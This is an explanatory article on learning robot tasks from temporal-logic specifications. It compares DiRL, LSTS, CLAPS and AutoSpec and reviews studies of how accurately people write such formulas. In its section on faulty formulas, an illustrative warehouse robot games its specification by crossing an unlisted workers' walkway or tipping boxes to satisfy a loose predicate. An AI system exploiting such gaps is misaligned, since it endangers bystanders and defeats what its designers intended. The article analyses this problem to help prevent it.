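NearObj; HoldingObj; LiftedObj; ObjAt[g]

In the first task, the gripper had to be open just above the block, then hold it, lift it off the table, and bring it to the goal g. A second task fixed the position of g, and a third let the robot choose between two pairs of goals. DiRL learned all three, although the third took longer. The baselines were ineffective. According to the 2025 tutorial, DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples on pick-and-place tasks.

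The Fetch formula helps the learner considerably. A designer who only wants the block at g could write "achieve ObjAt[g]". The other three predicates describe how to pick up a block, so they partly serve as reward shaping. All the methods received this help in some form, so it does not account for DiRL's advantage, but DiRL's results on Fetch do depend on a person having divided the task well.

### Limits of the method

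DiRL assumes that it can restart the environment from any state it has already seen. A simulator can do this by saving the state, but a physical robot cannot jump back to the doorway of S1 with the block in its gripper. Without such resets, DiRL would have to run all the earlier policies each time it practiced a later subtask. In the longest 16-Rooms task, practicing the eighth subtask on a path would mean completing seven others first. The number of samples needed would then grow faster than linearly with task length.

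DiRL also returns a single path, which it uses for every run. If some starting positions in S0 are close to the route through S1 and others are close to the route through S2, the best policy may use both routes, but DiRL chooses only one. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge both the reset assumption and the single path as limitations. They ran all their experiments in simulation and did not test the method on real robots.

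### Later methods

DiRL's user must also decide in advance how much training each edge receives. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called LSTS. LSTS trains on one subtask briefly, checks the results, and then selects the next one, favoring subtasks with higher returns. Once it has a reliable route to a vertex, it drops any subtasks that are useful only for reaching that vertex by another route. It starts every episode from an initial state and reaches later subtasks by running the policies it has already learned, so it does not need DiRL's resets.

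In one test of LSTS, an agent had to pick up one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal on a grid without touching lava. Over 10 trials, LSTS needed an average of 2.72 million interactions and DiRL needed 5.47 million, with success rates of 96% and 94%. LSTS therefore needed about half as many interactions as DiRL on this task, though the paper's introduction claims a reduction of "orders of magnitude". A version of DiRL that stopped training each edge once its policy had converged needed 4.06 million, so about half of the reduction came from replacing the fixed training budget.

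LSTS's approach can backfire on larger tasks. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) tested LSTS and DiRL on a 100-room task while evaluating AutoSpec, a tool that repairs specifications. LSTS spread its training over so many edges that it never succeeded on several later ones. DiRL also had a success rate near 0% with the original specification, but its more concentrated training produced enough successful runs for AutoSpec to work with.

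*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, which replaces DiRL's sampled success rates with proven lower bounds. CLAPS uses the same abstract graph but trains each edge policy together with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at most 1 where the subtask starts and at least some larger value λ in unsafe states. It must fall on average at every step until the robot reaches its target, so it is unlikely to climb as high as λ. A basic version of this argument proves that the subtask succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 90% when λ = 10. CLAPS uses a somewhat tighter bound for each edge and multiplies these bounds along a path.

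In a version of 9-Rooms with random noise, Žikelić and colleagues could not verify any policy trained on the whole task at once. CLAPS found a path of three subtasks with a proven success probability of at least 33.0%. The true probability may be much higher, since none of the trajectories they plotted touched a wall. To prove such a bound, CLAPS needs to know the equations that govern the robot's motion, which DiRL does not need. CLAPS may also fail to return a policy.

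DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and has to start again when the task changes. The more recent *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) keeps the division into subtasks but applies it to families of related tasks, such as moving the blocks of a tower one by one. Its method, DIBS, trains policies for a few tasks in the family and learns a rule for how the policy's parameters should change from one task to the next. It can then produce policies for the remaining tasks without further training. In other recent work, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner train a single policy on progressively larger parts of the specification. Their method moves on when the policy satisfies the current part by a large enough margin. If learning stalls, it can identify the subtask responsible and direct more training there.

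## Does a logical specification prevent reward misspecification?

A logical specification prevents only some kinds of reward misspecification. The designer no longer has to choose numbers that balance a goal against a constraint. But the learner still needs a reward, and translating the formula into one can change the task. The formula may also fail to match what the designer wants, and then even a perfect learner will produce the wrong behavior.

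### The case for specifications

In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that formulas are easier to write than rewards because their syntax is close to natural language. They write their warehouse task as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", where g means "at the target" and o means "at an obstacle". This formula forbids collisions however long the detour is. Under the reward, the robot gained ten points by clipping a shelf instead of taking a thirty-step detour. Raising the collision penalty from 20 to 40 would fix that case, but the robot would still gain ten points by clipping a shelf with a fifty-step detour.

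Formulas are also easy to combine. To add a second delivery, the designer adds a semicolon and another "eventually". Adding a term to a hand-written reward, by contrast, can upset the balance among the existing terms.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives two more reasons to prefer formulas. Anyone can check a trained policy against the formula, regardless of how the policy was trained, and an algorithm that has the formula in advance can use its structure, as DiRL does when it builds subtasks.

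These arguments are reasonable, but the Penn group's experiments compared learning algorithms. They didn't test whether people make fewer mistakes writing formulas than writing rewards.

### When no reward matches the formula

A common way to learn from a formula is to translate it into a discounted reward and run a standard algorithm. Alur and colleagues proved that this cannot always work for tasks without a time limit, even one as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

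The tutorial illustrates the problem using the agent introduced earlier, which earns 1 for every step at the goal. Its risky policy succeeds half the time and has an expected discounted reward of 4.5 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A patient policy takes the agent to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability ε at each step.

The patient policy always reaches the goal eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 1. But if ε is 0.01, the agent waits 100 steps on average, and discounting removes most of the reward. The patient policy is worth only

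εγ² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)] = 0.0081 / (0.1 × 0.109) ≈ 0.74

The policy that fails half the time therefore scores higher under this reward. Raising γ to 0.995 fixes this case, with values of about 99.5 for the risky policy and 132 for the patient one. If ε is 0.001, however, the risky policy again scores higher. In general, the patient policy scores higher only when ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ. The designer has to choose γ without knowing ε, and for any γ below 1 there is an ε small enough to reverse the ranking.

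A cleverer reward doesn't help, because the theorem covers every discounted reward, including those that depend on the agent's whole history. To be useful, a reward must give a higher total for reaching the goal than for never reaching it. Because of discounting, the first t steps determine almost all of that total, for some t. In an environment where the patient route nearly always takes longer than t steps, that route earns about as much as never reaching the goal. If the risky route reaches the goal at once with a probability just below 1, the reward favors the risky route.

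The proof assumes the reward is fixed without knowing the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite work by Bozkurt and others showing that a suitable discount factor exists for any formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard temporal logic for infinite runs. But the right factor depends on the transition probabilities.

Another option is to average the rewards over an infinite run instead of discounting them. If the agent earns 1 per step once it has reached the goal, its long-run average is 1 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one. Alur and colleagues show that the expected average then equals the satisfaction probability. They also prove that no single reward machine of this kind works in every environment for a task such as "visit b infinitely often".

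### Why a deadline helps

Even if an algorithm does not translate the formula into a reward, it cannot be guaranteed to learn "eventually reach the goal" from a fixed amount of data. The usual guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), is that after a number of samples known in advance, the algorithm will very likely have a nearly optimal policy. That number can depend on the size of the MDP and the required precision, but not on the transition probabilities.

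A simplified version of the argument uses two corridors, each ending in a door. The robot must choose one corridor and cannot turn back. In environment A, the left door has a one-in-a-million chance of opening at each attempt and the right door never opens. In environment B, the doors are swapped. With unlimited time, the robot always succeeds if it chose the correct corridor and never succeeds otherwise.

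Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to return a good policy after 10,000 samples. About 99% of the time, no door opens during those samples, so the data are the same in both environments and the algorithm can't distinguish them. Whatever policy it returns will then fail at least half the time in A or in B. Allowing more samples doesn't make the guarantee possible, because the same argument applies to doors that open even less often.

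A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 40 steps, it succeeds with probability at most 0.004% even in the better corridor, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. According to the tutorial, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that PAC guarantees are possible exactly for specifications that can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

SPECTRL tasks with a fixed number of steps are of this kind, and the 1-or-0 reward described earlier is faithful to them, though sparse. But the designer's choice of deadline can change which policy is best. In the waiting example with ε = 0.01, the patient policy reaches the goal within 40 steps only 32% of the time, so the risky policy is better. With a deadline of 70 steps or more, the patient policy is better. A designer who wants the robot to arrive eventually, but sets a deadline of 40 steps to make training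 practical, has specified a different task from the one they intended.

Shaping can introduce errors that the sparse reward avoids. SPECTRL's margins can favor a less reliable policy. DiRL's edge rewards can favor a shortcut through an obstacle, although its measured success rates would reveal the shortcut.

### When the formula is wrong

Measuring success against the formula cannot reveal a mistake in the formula itself. Suppose a designer gives a warehouse robot the following specification, invented for illustration:

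achieve (box at B) ensuring (avoid shelves)

The shortest route to B crosses a workers' walkway that the designer forgot to mention in the specification. The robot has 200 steps to finish the task. If it goes around the walkway, it sometimes runs out of time, so it succeeds in 97% of runs. If it crosses the walkway, it succeeds in 99%. An algorithm that maximizes the satisfaction probability will choose to cross, and the designer can't tell from the 99% success rate that anything is wrong.

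A poor predicate can also lead to reward hacking, even though a formula has replaced the hand-written reward. If "box at B" checks only that the box's tag is within a meter of B's center, the robot can save time by tipping the box onto the floor as it passes.

Once the designer notices the missing constraint, they still need a way to test it. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that every predicate can be evaluated in every state, which they call a common assumption in the field. If the robot's state doesn't include the workers' positions, the designer can't write "keep away from workers" and can only ban the robot from the walkway, even when it's empty.

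A SPECTRL user must also give each predicate a numerical value, and the choice of units can implicitly weight some predicates more than others. In the quadcopter example, the clearance margin of 0.5 set the reward because it was smaller than the others, including 1.5 for fuel. Had the user measured fuel in units ten times larger, its margin would have been 0.15, and the policy could have gotten a higher reward by saving fuel and flying closer to the obstacle. Changing the units doesn't affect which runs satisfy the formula, but it can change which policy gets the highest reward.

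A true-or-false specification also cannot express graded preferences. Suppose one policy succeeds in 95% of runs and crashes in the other 5%, while a second succeeds in 94% and stops safely in the rest. Most designers would prefer the second, but the first has the higher satisfaction probability. A reward machine could rank them correctly, but only if someone set its reward values by hand. Alur and colleagues mention research on lexicographic objectives, which rank several specifications by priority, but SPECTRL has no such ranking.

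### How accurately people use temporal logic

Formulas can make tasks easier to specify only if people understand them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well students and researchers understand LTL. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

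They first collected common errors from 90 students on a logic course, then asked three more groups to translate English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, and all had some experience with LTL.

| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
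| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In LTL, "if a worker is near, move slowly" applies only to the first step of a run unless "always" comes before it. These error rates probably overstate how often people get ordinary formulas wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed many misconceptions in the first round.

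SPECTRL's syntax rules out this mistake, since every predicate must appear under "achieve" or "ensuring". It also has no "until", an operator that many respondents misunderstood. But a user can still put "ensuring" inside the wrong brackets, so a constraint covers only one leg of a journey. English keywords can also mislead. One tool used "after" to mean "in the next state", which confused students, and the researchers switched to "next_state" in a later round.

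SPECTRL's formulas describe finite runs, and a follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested people on a version of LTL for such runs. Two successive classes taking a course on the subject wrote 21% and 25% of their formulas incorrectly. Respondents recruited through a research symposium on finite-run logics got 34% wrong. Students new to temporal logic, who wrote ordinary LTL, got 66% wrong before their lecture on it and 63% wrong on a harder survey afterwards. The groups answered different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but even specialists made frequent mistakes.

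A designer might still catch such mistakes by reading the formula carefully. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, which adds numerical tests and time windows. They showed 62 participants maps from a capture-the-flag game, each with a formula restricting the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan satisfying the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

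Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Presenting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants usually recognized a formula that guaranteed a win, but usually failed to notice when a formula allowed a loss. A designer who makes the same error would approve the warehouse formula without noticing the walkway. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were about as confident when wrong as when right.

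In *STL*, a follow-up with the same short title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a formula valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. One of these groups also received feedback on whether its routes obeyed the formula.

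Accuracy was 67% with feedback, 66% without it, and 62% for people who drew no routes. The differences were not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. One likely reason is that an invalid formula can still allow many winning routes, so finding three of them is weak evidence that the formula is valid. One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for ways it could.

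Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people runs that satisfy the formula by only a small margin. SPECTRL's quantitative semantics could identify such runs. But the margins depend only on predicates already in the formula, so a run across the walkway might have a wide margin and never be shown.

None of these studies had people write or check reward functions for the same tasks, so they don't show that rewards are safer. They also didn't test SPECTRL. The formulas in the 2024 experiment had 43 to 97 symbols, and SPECTRL's are usually shorter.

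Better tools may reduce the errors. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, an interface that lets people describe an agent's behavior with finite-run temporal logic. Participants with no training in logic were able to use it, but some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraints. Both errors would matter in a robot's specification. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) instead built a tutor that targets common misunderstandings.

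### Repairing a specification automatically

A formula can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. AutoSpec, the tool by Ambadkar and colleagues, looks for edges in the abstract graph where the trained policy performs poorly. It then tries four changes in order, until one raises the edge's success rate above a threshold set by the user:

- SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that runs have reached, and marks areas where runs broke the constraint as unsafe.
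- AddRefine adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- PastRefine narrows the starting region to states from which runs tend to succeed.
- OrRefine adds a route to the target through another vertex in the graph.

In one 9-Rooms test, part of the goal region lay in a blocked room where the agent got stuck. SeqRefine removed that part, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In 100-room environments with randomly placed walls and regions, DiRL succeeded about 20% of the time alone and about 60% with AutoSpec, while the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds.

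AutoSpec needs some successful runs, so it could not repair the specification for LSTS, which had no successful runs on several edges of the 100-room task described earlier.

Every run that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original. This guarantee prevents AutoSpec from making the task easier by dropping a requirement, but it doesn't help if the original formula was wrong. AutoSpec uses only the formula and the agent's runs, so it has no information about what the designer intended. In the warehouse example, nothing would lead it to ban the walkway, because crossing it breaks no stated constraint. If the robot usually tipped boxes out near the edge of B, SeqRefine could shrink the target to that edge and exclude the place where the designer wanted the boxes.

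Information about intent has to come from a person. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and an algorithm searches for a formula that fits the labels. In one example, the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, rejects a pickup and delivery at the same moment, and adds the hint that a delivery must follow every pickup. The algorithm finds two formulas that fit these answers, then shows the user two pickups followed by one delivery, a run that satisfies only one of the formulas. The user rejects the run, which eliminates that formula. This method can correct a misunderstanding about the order of events without the user having to write any logic. But the example runs list only pickups and deliveries, so the user could not tell from them whether the robot had crossed a walkway.
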